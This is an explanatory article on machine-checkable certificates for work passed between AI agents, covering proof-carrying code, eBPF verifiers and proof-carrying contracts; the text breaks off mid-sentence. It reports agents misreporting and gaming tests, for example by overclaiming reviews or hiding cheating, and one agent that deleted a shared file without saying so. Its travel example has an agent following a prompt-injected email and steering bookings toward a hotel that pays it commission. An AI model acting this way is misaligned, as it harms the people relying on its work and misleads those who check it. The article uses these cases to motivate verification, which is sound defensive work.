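# Machine-checkable certificates for work handed between AI agents

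## Handoffs between agents, and what a certificate adds

A machine-checkable certificate is data that accompanies a result and lets a program confirm a stated claim about it. For example, the factors 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them to check. Computer scientists have built such certificates into software libraries since the 1990s, and they could now also be used in work that AI agents do for one another.

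An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can carry out a task in many steps, such as editing code, querying a database, or passing part of the job to another agent. When that other agent belongs to a different organisation, the recipient of the finished work must decide whether to rely on it. The recipient can usually either trust the sender or redo the work, but redoing it defeats the purpose of delegating. A certificate would give the recipient a third option. Below, the *producer* is the agent that did the work, or the organisation running it, and the *consumer* is the agent or organisation that receives it.

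### What changes hands

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open standard for exchanges between agents from different vendors, and it is a reasonable example of what a handoff contains. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, counts four objects in it. An agent card lists who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state. Messages carry text, files or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. The consumer does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This is deliberate, as the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes among its goals that agents can work together without access to each other's internal state. Producers have reasons to want this, since their methods may be trade secrets and their data confidential.

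So the consumer holds an artifact and a status of "completed" that the producer set. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) review the evidence on agents up to August 2026. They conclude that A2A and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, make systems easier to connect to each other but do not establish trustworthy delegation. They call success "verifiable" only if someone can check it with evidence from outside the model's narrative.

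The producer and the consumer of the work also want different things, so the producer may withhold information or cut corners. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies it to AI. The paper says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though it cites experiments in which models behaved differently when under evaluation. It also says that hidden agendas are likely to become more of a problem once agents act for many different users and firms. Between organisations, the principal-agent problem can arise without a scheming model, because the producer gets paid when the consumer accepts the work and every extra hour of computing comes out of the producer's margin.

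### What a report of success is worth

Agents sometimes cheat, and how often depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports rates at the high end of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The individual figures are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

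A consumer that knew which model it was dealing with could at least price this risk. Under A2A it need not learn even that.

Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is of limited help. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations attempted it some of the time. When asked whether they had done anything prohibited, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

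In much misreporting, the agent presents unfinished work as finished without cheating in this sense. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review, each set small enough for the model to take in at once. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs they either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

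Sometimes the agent did check its work, but against the wrong thing. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs, of which 35 ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. The agents could not see the real acceptance criterion, so they had made up their own. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. The new default was never used because the user interface still requested 100 results at a time.

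If the consumer uses another AI to judge the work, the judge may miss false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer-service agents that announced a refund or a booking when the database showed none. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no AI judge that read the transcripts scored above 0.65 at spotting these cases, even with the full task description, because confident closing language swayed them. A crude classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83, which is good enough to decide what a human should look at first. False announcements made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecom support, where a simulated customer could independently check the result. This suggests that independent checks help, but Advani warns that one such domain cannot show that the check caused the drop.

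Tests are better evidence than a report, but they check a program's behaviour on only a few inputs, and a producer that knows those inputs can write a program that works only on them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had seen anything from a teammate, 33% of them cheated.

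### A certificate, worked through

Suppose a factory earns 3 per tonne on one product and 2 per tonne on another, and can make at most 4 tonnes altogether. It wants to choose x tonnes of the first and y tonnes of the second to maximize 3x + 2y, where x + y is at most 4 and neither x nor y is negative. The producer agent's answer is 12, at x = 4 and y = 0.

Half of this claim is easy to confirm. The plan stays within capacity, neither amount is negative, and 3·4 + 2·0 is indeed 12, so 12 is within reach. The other half says that no plan does better, and there are infinitely many plans. For that half the producer sends a certificate, which consists of the number 3. The consumer multiplies the capacity limit by it and gets

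3x + 2y ≤ 3x + 3y = 3(x + y) ≤ 3 · 4 = 12.

The first inequality holds because y is not negative, and the second holds because x + y is at most 4. Every permitted plan therefore earns 12 or less, and one plan earns exactly 12, so the consumer has confirmed the optimum without solving the problem.

A program can do this without understanding algebra. Given a multiplier m, it tests that m is not negative, that m is at least as large as each of the earnings 3 and 2, and that 4m equals the claimed optimum. Suppose a dishonest producer claims that the best plan is x = 3, y = 1, worth 11. Its certificate would need 4m = 11, so m = 2.75, which is smaller than 3, and the program rejects it. No other multiplier satisfies 4m = 11, so no producer, however capable, can make a valid certificate for this claim.

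The field's vocabulary attaches to the parts of this example:

- The *certificate* is the data that comes with the output, here the multiplier 3.
- The *checker* is the program, chosen by the consumer, that accepts or rejects the certificate.
- The *specification* is the precise formal statement that the certificate is meant to establish: that 12 is the largest value of 3x + 2y under the stated limits.
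- *Soundness* is the property that the checker never accepts a false claim. For cryptographic proofs the requirement is slightly weaker, and a false claim may get through with negligible probability.
- The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for acceptance to mean what it says. It includes the checker and the machine it runs on, and leaves out whatever the producer used to find the answer.

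The specification also limits what the certificate guarantees. If the factory actually earns 2.50 on the second product, the certificate is still valid and the plan still maximises 3x + 2y, but the specification has the wrong objective.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

The producer has to search for an optimum. The certificate records why no better solution exists, and checking that reason is usually quicker than finding it. For a problem like the factory's with thousands of variables and limits, the certificate has one multiplier per limit. The checker goes through the coefficients once, even though the solver may have run for hours. In linear programming, whenever an optimum exists, some set of multipliers proves it.

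Computer scientists call a program that delivers such evidence with every answer a certifying algorithm. In the general form described in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013), the program receives an input x and returns an output y together with a certificate w, also called a witness. The checker reads all three and accepts if w proves that y is a correct output for x. LEDA, a library of algorithms, adopted the idea around 1995, according to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019). One of its programs decides whether a network can be drawn on a page with no two links crossing. When the answer is yes, the program returns a description of such a drawing. When the answer is no, it returns a piece of the network that has one of two known forms, neither of which can be drawn without a crossing. Unlike the evidence for "yes", this evidence depended on someone first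 discovering a theorem.

The method is limited because many true claims have no known short certificate. If the factory could sell only whole tonnes and had thousands of products and limits, the multipliers would generally no longer prove that a plan is optimal, and most computer scientists believe that no equally short certificate would work in every case.

The checker must also be trustworthy. An error in LEDA goes unnoticed only if a module gives a wrong output and the checker misses it. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) repeats the standard advice that a checker should be simple enough that its correctness is easy to establish, or else be formally verified, and that it should preferably run in time proportional to the size of its input. *GraphTrials* (2024) adds a condition on the evidence, that there be a simple proof that an accepted witness implies a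 correct output. A consumer that cannot follow why acceptance implies correctness is trusting whoever wrote the checker instead of the producer.

### Three deliverables

Most delegated work looks less tidy than the factory's plan. Take a wholesaler whose agent hands three jobs to an outside contractor's agent.

The first job is to rewrite the wholesaler's invoicing program so that it runs faster. The wholesaler wants to know that the new program produces the same invoice as the old one for every possible order. Testing can't establish this, however many orders are tried, because some possible orders will remain untested.

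For the second job, the contractor runs a long calculation on the wholesaler's sales data and sends back one number. The claim is about a single run, namely that this program gives this number on this data. The wholesaler could confirm it by running the program again, but that would mean doing the whole calculation it was trying to avoid, and there may be no multiplier to shorten the work.

The third deliverable is a written summary of several hundred reviews of the wholesaler's suppliers. A program can confirm that each quotation occurs in some review and that the counts add up. Evidence that the agent opened every review would also help, given what Smyth and colleagues found. But the wholesaler mostly cares whether the summary is fair and picks out what matters, and no one has a formula for either.

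### Splitting work until someone can verify it

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, treat the difficulty of verification as a property of the task that should be settled before work starts. In their framework, mathematical proofs and formally verified code permit delegation without trust, while open-ended research requires a trusted producer or expensive oversight. They therefore propose "contract-first decomposition", a rule that a consumer should delegate a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the consumer keeps splitting the task until each piece can be verified with available methods, such as formal proofs or automated tests.

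The rule suits the invoice program, which divides naturally into tax, discounts and totals. It works less well for the summary, where each quotation can be genuine and each count right while the selection still favors one supplier. Verifying the pieces therefore doesn't verify the whole unless someone also checks how they fit together. Tomašev and colleagues partly allow for this, accepting that people will disagree about subjective tasks even with precise rubrics, and that some errors surface long after acceptance. For such cases they propose that the producer post a financial bond and that a panel of human experts or AI agents settle disputes. In effect, they concede that splitting a task does not always produce parts that can be checked.

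They list four kinds of verification:

1. Direct inspection. The consumer examines the outcome itself, for instance by running tests on delivered code. The factory's multiplier belongs here, as a very cheap and very strong form of inspection. Tests are a weaker form, for the reason Vaid's experiments showed.
2. Audit by a trusted third party, such as a specialised auditing agent or a human expert, when the consumer lacks the skill or the access.
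3. Cryptographic proof that a particular program, on a given input, produced a certain output. Some of these are zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing else about the data.
4. Game-theoretic consensus. Several agents report a result, and the reward goes to those who gave the majority answer.

The fourth kind relies on the truth being the easiest thing for strangers to agree on. But agents built on the same underlying model may agree just as easily on the same mistake, and Tomašev and colleagues worry about dependence on a small number of models. They also propose that each agent in a chain of delegations pass signed statements about its subcontractors' work back up the chain.

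All this leaves open what the contractor's agent should actually attach to its work. Researchers and engineers have developed five answers:

- A proof about the delivered code or the proposed action, as in proof-carrying code, where a program arrives with a formal proof that it obeys the consumer's safety policy.
- A check of each translation, showing that this particular rewritten program preserves the behaviour of the original, whatever tool or agent did the rewriting.
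- A proof that a stated program really gave the stated result, which the consumer can check without a full rerun.
- A signed or attested record, in which a person, an organisation or a piece of hardware vouches for what software ran or what someone observed.
- Nothing formal, because what matters about the work, like the fairness of the supplier summary, will not go into a formal statement.

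## Proving a property of delivered code

If a program comes with a proof about its own instructions, the consumer does not need to know whether it came from a careful contractor, an AI agent that nobody has evaluated, or an intruder who altered the file in transit. The proof applies to the exact instructions the consumer is about to run, whereas a signature or a good reputation is evidence about the people behind the program, who can write bugs even if they are trustworthy.

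George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1990s under the name *proof-carrying code*. They started with operating systems, which can save time by running a user's program inside their own core. That is risky, because one stray write to memory there may crash the machine or expose another user's data. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), they showed how an operating system could accept such a program without trusting its author or checking the program while it runs.

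### From policy to proof

The exchange goes like this:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. The policy contains the rules of proof that the consumer accepts, a precondition (what the consumer guarantees about the machine when it starts the program), and a procedure called a verification-condition generator.
2. The generator turns the code and the policy into one logical formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
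3. The producer proves the formula by any method it likes, and sends the code and the proof together.
4. The consumer runs the generator on the code that arrived, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes that formula.
5. The consumer runs the code as often as it wants, with no further safety checks.

The fourth step must repeat work the producer has already done. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the producer computes the verification condition to prove it, and the consumer computes it again to know what the proof must establish. If the consumer accepted the producer's copy instead, it could receive a valid proof about a different, harmless program.

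The generator works backwards from the last instruction to the first, collecting requirements. For an instruction that reads memory, it adds the requirement that the address is readable, and for one that writes, that the address is writable. An addition creates no new requirement, but the generator substitutes the sum for the register that receives it wherever that register appears in the requirements already collected. At a branch, the generator keeps the requirements of both paths, each applying only under the condition that sends the program down that path. The finished formula covers every starting state that satisfies the precondition.

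Necula and Lee illustrate this with a table that an operating system keeps about its users. Each entry has two words, a tag and a piece of data. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but it may write the data only if the tag is not zero. This rule is finer than ordinary memory protection because permission to write one word depends on the contents of another. Their sample program has seven instructions and adds one to the data if the tag allows it. After simplification, its verification condition requires that both words be readable and that the data be writable whenever the tag is not zero. The precondition guarantees exactly that, so the condition can be proved, and checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds. The proof works even though the program computes the new value before it checks the tag, a common way to keep a processor busy.

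To show that a proof of the verification condition makes a program safe, Necula and Lee describe an imaginary processor that works like the real one but checks every memory access and stops at a forbidden one. They then prove that if the verification condition has a proof, and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, the imaginary processor never stops at a forbidden access. The real processor has no such checks, but since they would always succeed, it behaves the same way without them. The theorem does not guarantee that the program finishes, because a program that loops forever without touching forbidden memory also counts as safe.

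An attacker who changes the code usually changes its verification condition too, so the old proof no longer fits and the checker rejects the code. If the checker still accepts after changes to the code, the proof or both, the code is still safe under this policy.

### A loop over four items

Suppose the producer delivers a program that adds up an array of four numbers, a[0] to a[3]:

```
i = 0
sum = 0
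while i < n:
    sum = sum + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The consumer guarantees that n is 4, and its policy permits reading a[k] only when k is 0, 1, 2 or 3.

A loop is awkward for a generator that works backwards, because the last instruction of the loop leads to the first one again. So the producer must also supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here 0 ≤ i ≤ 4 will do. The consumer doesn't take the invariant on trust. With n = 4 filled in, its generator produces three conditions:

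- Entry: 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 4.
- Safe read: if 0 ≤ i ≤ 4 and i < 4, then 0 ≤ i ≤ 3.
- Next round: if 0 ≤ i ≤ 4 and i < 4, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ 4.

All three conditions hold for whole numbers. The first shows that the invariant is true at the start, the second that each read is safe, and the third that the invariant stays true from one round to the next. An array of four million items would still give three conditions, with a larger number in them.

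Now the producer writes "i at most n" instead of "i less than n", one of the commonest slips in programming. The safe-read condition becomes: if 0 ≤ i ≤ 4 and i ≤ 4, then 0 ≤ i ≤ 3. At i = 4 the first part is true and the second is false, so the condition fails and has no proof. (The next-round condition fails there too.)

The producer might try a different invariant, such as 0 ≤ i ≤ 3. This makes the read safe, but the next-round condition fails, since i = 3 leads to i = 4. No invariant can work, because the entry condition requires it to hold at 0, the next-round condition then requires it to hold at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the read at 4 is out of bounds. Testing could easily miss this bug, because the loop reads one extra number from the memory after the array, and the total is still correct if that number is zero.

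The proof does not establish that the total is correct, though. If the producer had typed a minus sign instead of the plus sign, the three conditions would be the same and the checker would accept the program.

### The packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that check each message arriving from the network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Running filters in the operating system's core saves the time it would take to hand every unwanted message to an application. The policy let a filter read the message and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also banned loops, so every filter was certain to finish.

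They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, the human-readable form of machine instructions, for a 175 MHz processor.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

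The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Each took 5 to 10 seconds to produce with a theorem prover that Necula and Lee call a toy. The prover sometimes could not finish a proof until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic.

Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 recorded packets and compared them with three established ways of keeping such programs safe. The Berkeley Packet Filter, which interprets each filter step by step and checks as it goes, was about ten times slower, mostly because interpreting is slow. Filters written in the safe part of the language Modula-3 took about twice as long, according to Necula's later summary. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code. This last comparison is the most informative because it used the same hand-written filters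 with the checks added, so the difference is roughly the time the checks take. Since the proof had to be checked before the filter could run, the TCP filter had to process 1,200 packets before it overtook the interpreted version and 28,000 before it overtook fault isolation. At the thousand packets a second that they saw on their network, that is about one second and about half a minute.

Necula and Lee also tried a program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of a packet's header. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and the proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But they had to write the loop invariant by hand, which they call the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of a program, especially one with many conditionals in a row, although theirs did not.

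The experiments established memory safety for small programs, and termination where the policy ruled out loops. In the 1997 paper, Necula added type safety for a hand-optimised function that sums a list, which means the function never uses a value as the wrong type, such as a number as an address. The framework could in principle cover much more. Necula and Lee suggest proving that a program always releases the locks it takes or stays within resource limits, and letting a producer and a consumer negotiate a policy on the spot, though they had not tried any of these.

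### What the consumer still trusts

Necula and Lee write proofs in a notation that reduces proof checking to type checking, which is what a compiler does when it rejects code that adds a number to a piece of text. Their checker is only about five pages of C, and they say a consumer who distrusts it can write another.

But the trusted base also includes the generator and the rules of proof, and the rules are easy to get wrong. In ordinary arithmetic, a + b − b always equals a. A 64-bit register wraps round to zero when it overflows, so in Necula and Lee's formal arithmetic for such registers, the rule holds only if a fits in a register. If a policy includes the rule without that restriction, even a correct checker may accept a false proof. Necula admits choosing the arithmetic axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding them as needed.

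In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel asks who will verify the verifier, and tries to shrink the trusted base by starting from the smallest possible set of axioms. Users of the system in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* must trust only a definition of safety written in logic and a C program that checks proofs and loads the code. The program uses no libraries and is short enough for someone to inspect in machine language, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

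### Compilers and proofs

Most programmers write in a language such as C rather than assembly, and a compiler translates their code into machine instructions. If the compiler has a bug, a proof about the source program may not hold for those instructions. Two established methods address this problem, and their names are easy to confuse.

A *certified compiler* comes with a proof about the compiler itself, which covers every program it translates. The best-known example is CompCert, a compiler for C. A *certifying compiler* instead produces a proof about the resulting code each time it translates a program, and the consumer can check that proof.

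The difference matters more between organisations than within one. If the wholesaler receives source code, it can run CompCert itself and rely on the result. If it receives only machine code and the contractor's assurance that CompCert produced it, the theorem about CompCert doesn't help, because nothing in the delivery proves that claim. A certifying compiler supplies evidence with the machine code, and the wholesaler can check such evidence even if the contractor used a modified compiler or none at all.

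In 1997, Necula doubted that proving properties of finished machine code would scale to realistic programs, and thought certifying compilers were more promising. A compiler already has the information that shows the source program is safe, so it can translate that information along with the code. His only example at the time was a compiler for a small experimental language.

*Typed assembly language* applies the same idea to types. An ordinary assembly program doesn't record whether the 64 bits in a register are a number, an address or a character. A typed assembly program keeps that information from the source, for example that a certain register holds the address of a list of integers. A checker can then reject type errors, such as an instruction that uses one of those integers as an address. The checker needs neither the source program nor the compiler, and the type labels are usually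 much shorter than a written-out proof.

### Doing without the producer's proof

The most widely adopted techniques require even less work from the producer. Java programs are distributed as bytecode, which consists of instructions for a virtual machine and includes some type information. The receiving computer checks the types before it runs the program, and checks other things, such as whether an array index is in range, while the program runs. Necula and Lee objected that these types were too coarse to express a rule like the one about tags and data. WebAssembly, the low-level format that web browsers run alongside JavaScript, works broadly the same way. The browser checks types in a single pass and confines each program to its own block of memory, using run-time checks where necessary.

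In Linux, the consumer does much more of the work. The kernel, the core of the operating system, accepts small programs in a format called eBPF, a descendant of the Berkeley Packet Filter that performed so badly in Necula and Lee's comparison. Before one of these programs may run, a part of the kernel called the verifier follows the possible paths through it, tracking what each register might contain. The producer supplies no proof. Fink (2026) points out in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* that with this approach the kernel need not trust a compiler or anything else outside itself. But the verifier has to rederive facts that the compiler may have already derived and discarded, and when it can't, it rejects a safe program. The analysis has also become hard to audit, and a bug in it can let a malicious program through.

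Several groups now want to bring proofs back. Sun's *bpf* (2025), a proposed set of changes to the Linux kernel, keeps the existing verifier and supplements it with proofs from a solver outside the kernel. In one of Sun's examples, a calculation can only give 0 or −134, and the program takes a later path only if the result is −136. The verifier's estimate of the possible values is too loose to exclude −136, so it examines this unreachable path, finds a fault there and rejects the program. Under Sun's scheme, the kernel instead sends the solver the condition to be proved, the solver finds a proof, and the kernel checks it. The proof in this example has 715 steps and takes up about 17 kilobytes.

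The solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, while Sun's checker has about 5,000. With the checker, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had previously rejected. The largest proof was 8.4 megabytes, and checking it took up to about three seconds. That is a lot of evidence for one program, but today developers have to rewrite programs that fail verification by trial and error.

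Fink's group at the Technical University of Munich goes further and moves the whole search out of the kernel. Its certificates contain the loop invariants. The kernel checks the same three conditions as in the four-item array example: each invariant holds on entry, still holds after an iteration of the loop, and justifies every memory access. The prototype handles only part of eBPF so far, and Fink calls the results preliminary, though checking seems to do particularly well on larger programs. In *VEP*, Wu, Feng and colleagues ask programmers to annotate their C code. A compiler then carries the annotations down to the bytecode, where a small checker uses them.

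The hardest part of Fink's project may be the safety policy. eBPF programs can call many functions inside the kernel, and both the functions and the format keep changing. The certificate generator and the checker must agree on what is safe in every case, and someone has to keep them in agreement as Linux develops. Necula and Lee's packet filters didn't have this problem because they used only two areas of memory and had no loops.

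### Code traded between agents

Adam Chlipala, who did his doctorate under Necula, has argued that proof-carrying code suits AI agents. In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, he imagines agents passing skills to one another as code, much as bacteria exchange genes. An agent that found a better method could sell it to others, including competitors with good reason to distrust the seller, and the buyer would run its proof checker before installing the code.

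For most behavioural properties (what a program does when it runs, such as whether it halts), no general procedure can decide whether any given program has the property, so a buyer that analyses the code itself may not get an answer. The code's author already has some idea why it works. Making every buyer rediscover that is wasteful, and a proof is the most complete way to pass it on. The buyer's checker then only has to confirm that each step of the proof follows one of a fixed set of rules.

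Chlipala compares proofs with the two defences that most people rely on now. One is a digital signature, which confirms where code came from. In the event-stream incident, a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and added an attack that took effect only in certain circumstances involving bitcoin. The package did come from its maintainer, so a check of its origin would have found nothing wrong. The other defence is a sandbox, which confines a program while it runs. A sandbox slows every run, can often respond to misbehaviour only by halting the program, and can't show the buyer whether the program computes the right answer.

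What a proof adds depends on the specification, and Chlipala distinguishes three kinds:

- *Functional correctness* fixes what the code must compute, for instance exactly which mathematical function. It usually demands the most work, and the proof tends to draw on insights that are not obvious even to other programmers.
- *Isolation* requires only that the code stay out of the way of the rest of the system. Memory safety belongs here, and most of the early work on proof-carrying code concerned it. Languages such as Rust now establish it almost automatically, as long as the programmer avoids the features marked unsafe.
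- *Side-channel security* rules out leaks through physical behaviour. If a password check takes slightly longer when the first letter is right, an attacker with a stopwatch can work out the password one letter at a time. Chlipala's own research includes proofs that certain hardware and compilers have no such timing leaks.

Researchers have built substantial prototypes for all three, but they differ greatly in what they would catch. JavaScript is a memory-safe language, so a proof of memory safety would have let the event-stream attack through. To stop it, a buyer would have needed either a full description of what the package should do or a stricter isolation policy that someone had thought of before the attack, such as one forbidding a text-stream package from accessing bitcoin wallets.

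For most of the history of proof-carrying code, the practical objection was that writing the proofs took too much work for almost everyone, but AI has weakened that objection. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the project behind F*, a programming language designed for proofs, reports that agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs since late 2025. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports that agents wrote and verified security software that includes TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure web connections.

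The remaining difficulty, in Chlipala's view, is choosing the right specification, since a proof of the wrong property can give the buyer false confidence and leave it worse off than no proof would. The wholesaler that wants a faster invoicing program would gain something from a proof of memory safety, but a memory-safe program can still charge the wrong tax. The wholesaler needs a proof of functional correctness, and it can use its old program as a precise specification of what every invoice should be, whereas a firm that orders new software has to write that specification itself.

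## Proving that each action keeps an agreement

Proof-carrying code suits a contractor that delivers a program, but many jobs are a series of actions, such as paying a supplier, booking a room or sending a document. An agent doing such a job usually picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no finished program to prove anything about. The agent can still prove that its next step keeps an agreement both sides accepted beforehand, whatever the outcome of that step.

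*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops this idea for a client that hires another company's agent and can't inspect it. The risk of having to pay compensation gives a firm a reason to honour an ordinary contract. An AI agent may not care about compensation, and money can't undo every harm, so the paper aims for a mechanism that prevents breaches.

In this scheme, the parties sign a formal contract, and the agent then works inside a program called the Airlock. The Airlock holds what the contract protects, such as money or documents, and the agent can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to run a tool. Each request must include a proof that the action complies with the contract. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the tool. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message and can try again. Anyone may host the Airlock, because signed evidence from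 the hardware lets both parties confirm which software is running.

### A contract for a three-night trip

In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange hotels for three nights and obtain a visa. Three clauses must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

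The contract also has a goal, which is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. Before work starts, the Airlock takes custody of the passport and holds 300 euros in escrow, separate from the travel budget. The agency gets the 300 euros when its agent proves that the goal has been met. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the money goes back to the family.

Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a rather shifty agent working under this contract:

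| Request | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere for up to 260 euros | Rejected | The hotel has no recorded rating |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere | Runs, and returns 5 | Asking for a rating breaks no clause |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere again | Runs, and returns 5 | The first rating stands |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | Runs, and returns 8 | Asking for a rating breaks no clause |
| Book Hotel Aurora for up to 900 euros | Runs | The rating is high enough and the total is 900 |
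| Send the passport to x@visa.io | Rejected | The address is not the consulate's |
| Claim payment before the visa arrives | Rejected | The goal does not hold yet |
| Claim payment once everything is in place | Runs, and releases 300 euros | The goal holds |

The agent chose the Belvedere because that hotel pays the agency a commission. It tried to send the passport to x@visa.io because of instructions in an email impersonating the visa office, an attack known as prompt injection. The Airlock rejects both calls without detecting the commission or the attack, because each call would require proving a false statement.

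### What each call must prove

The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved, for the same reason that the consumer in Necula's scheme computes its own verification condition. It builds the statement from the clauses, the part of the current state that the agent can see, and a model of the tool. The model lists every state that the call might produce, including intermediate states.

Write C(s) for "the clauses hold in state s". For a given call, the agent must prove that, for every state s that fits what it can see and satisfies C:

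1. the model allows at least one resulting state s′, and
2. C(s′) holds for every s′ that the model allows.

For the Aurora booking, nothing has been spent yet, and the 900-euro cap covers every charge, including fees. The total will be 0 if the booking fails and at most 900 if it succeeds, both below 2,000. The recorded rating is 8, and the passport stays where it is. The proof only requires checking the possible responses and doing the arithmetic. The Belvedere booking could succeed, which would leave the family with a hotel that has no qualifying rating, so Condition 2 is false and no proof exists.

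Without condition 1, a call for which the model listed no results would pass the check on harm, because it would be trivially true that all its results were harmless. Condition 1 also keeps the agency from collecting its payment early. The model of the payment tool allows a result only in states where the goal holds, so the agent can't prove condition 1 for the payment without proving the goal. The family doesn't have to approve the payment, so it can't withhold money the agency has earned.

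The world may change while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock therefore runs a control routine between calls, and the agent's proof must still hold after a stated number of these control steps. The routine can wait, correct a problem or end the contract, and the clauses must leave it enough room to act. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget of 1,000 euros, the jobs cost at most 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 10 minutes. Stopping can cost 20 euros, so the clause must keep the bill at or below 980 euros while the jobs run. If the routine checks every 5 minutes, it can safely wait only while the bill is at most 970 euros, because the bill can rise by 10 euros before the next check.

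### The theorems and their assumptions

The main theorem concerns commitment. From the moment the contract starts until it closes, the clauses hold at every instant, even in the middle of a call, whatever requests and attempted proofs the agent sends. Ciliberto and colleagues prove it one operation at a time: each operation starts in a state that satisfies the clauses and passes only through such states, so the next one starts in such a state too. They assume that:

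1. The proof checker accepts only true statements.
2. The model of each tool covers everything that can really happen during a call, including changes the call doesn't cause.
3. The control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and keeps them satisfied afterwards.
4. The Airlock follows its procedure. In particular, it runs exactly the call whose proof it checked, and only once.

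None of these assumptions requires the agent to behave well, but the second is hard to meet unless the agent is isolated. If the agent could also log in to the family's bank account directly, the models would have to cover anything it might do there.

A second theorem shows that a contract of the standard form ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts because a condition such as the escrow deposit is missing, the Airlock pays after the agent proves the goal, or the control routine terminates the contract for an agreed reason. If a contract with a deadline starts, payment or termination begins by that deadline. Neither theorem guarantees that the agent finishes the job or that the bank completes a transfer the Airlock has requested.

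The project's code repository contains the definitions and proofs in Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing proofs that a program can check). The repository matches them to the paper's results and lists their assumptions. Machine checking makes the step from assumptions to conclusions very reliable, but it provides no evidence that the assumptions hold for a particular bank or booking site.

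*Proof-Carrying Contracts* reports no experiments, and its travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues leave open whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, whether agents can find the proofs in time, and whether the arrangement is worthwhile overall. They suggest measuring completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls, since an Airlock that rejects every call would let no violations through but complete no tasks. They also warn that parties could use binding contracts to make threats more credible or to coordinate in ways that harm others. So far the theory covers one agent under one contract, and they leave subcontracting to a second paper.

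### When keeping the contract keeps the family safe

The theorem on commitment is about the Airlock's records, but the family cares about how much money leaves its account. To connect the two, Ciliberto and colleagues add two assumptions. *Fidelity* means that the records keep describing the world correctly while the contract runs. *Adequacy* means that whenever the records are true and satisfy the clauses, the world is safe in the sense the parties specified.

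Payments show what this takes. The Airlock pays through a provider that accepts instructions with a spending limit, such as single-use virtual cards. It writes each limit in a ledger before it sends the instruction, and never removes or lowers an entry. If the provider keeps charges within the limit, then for every instruction

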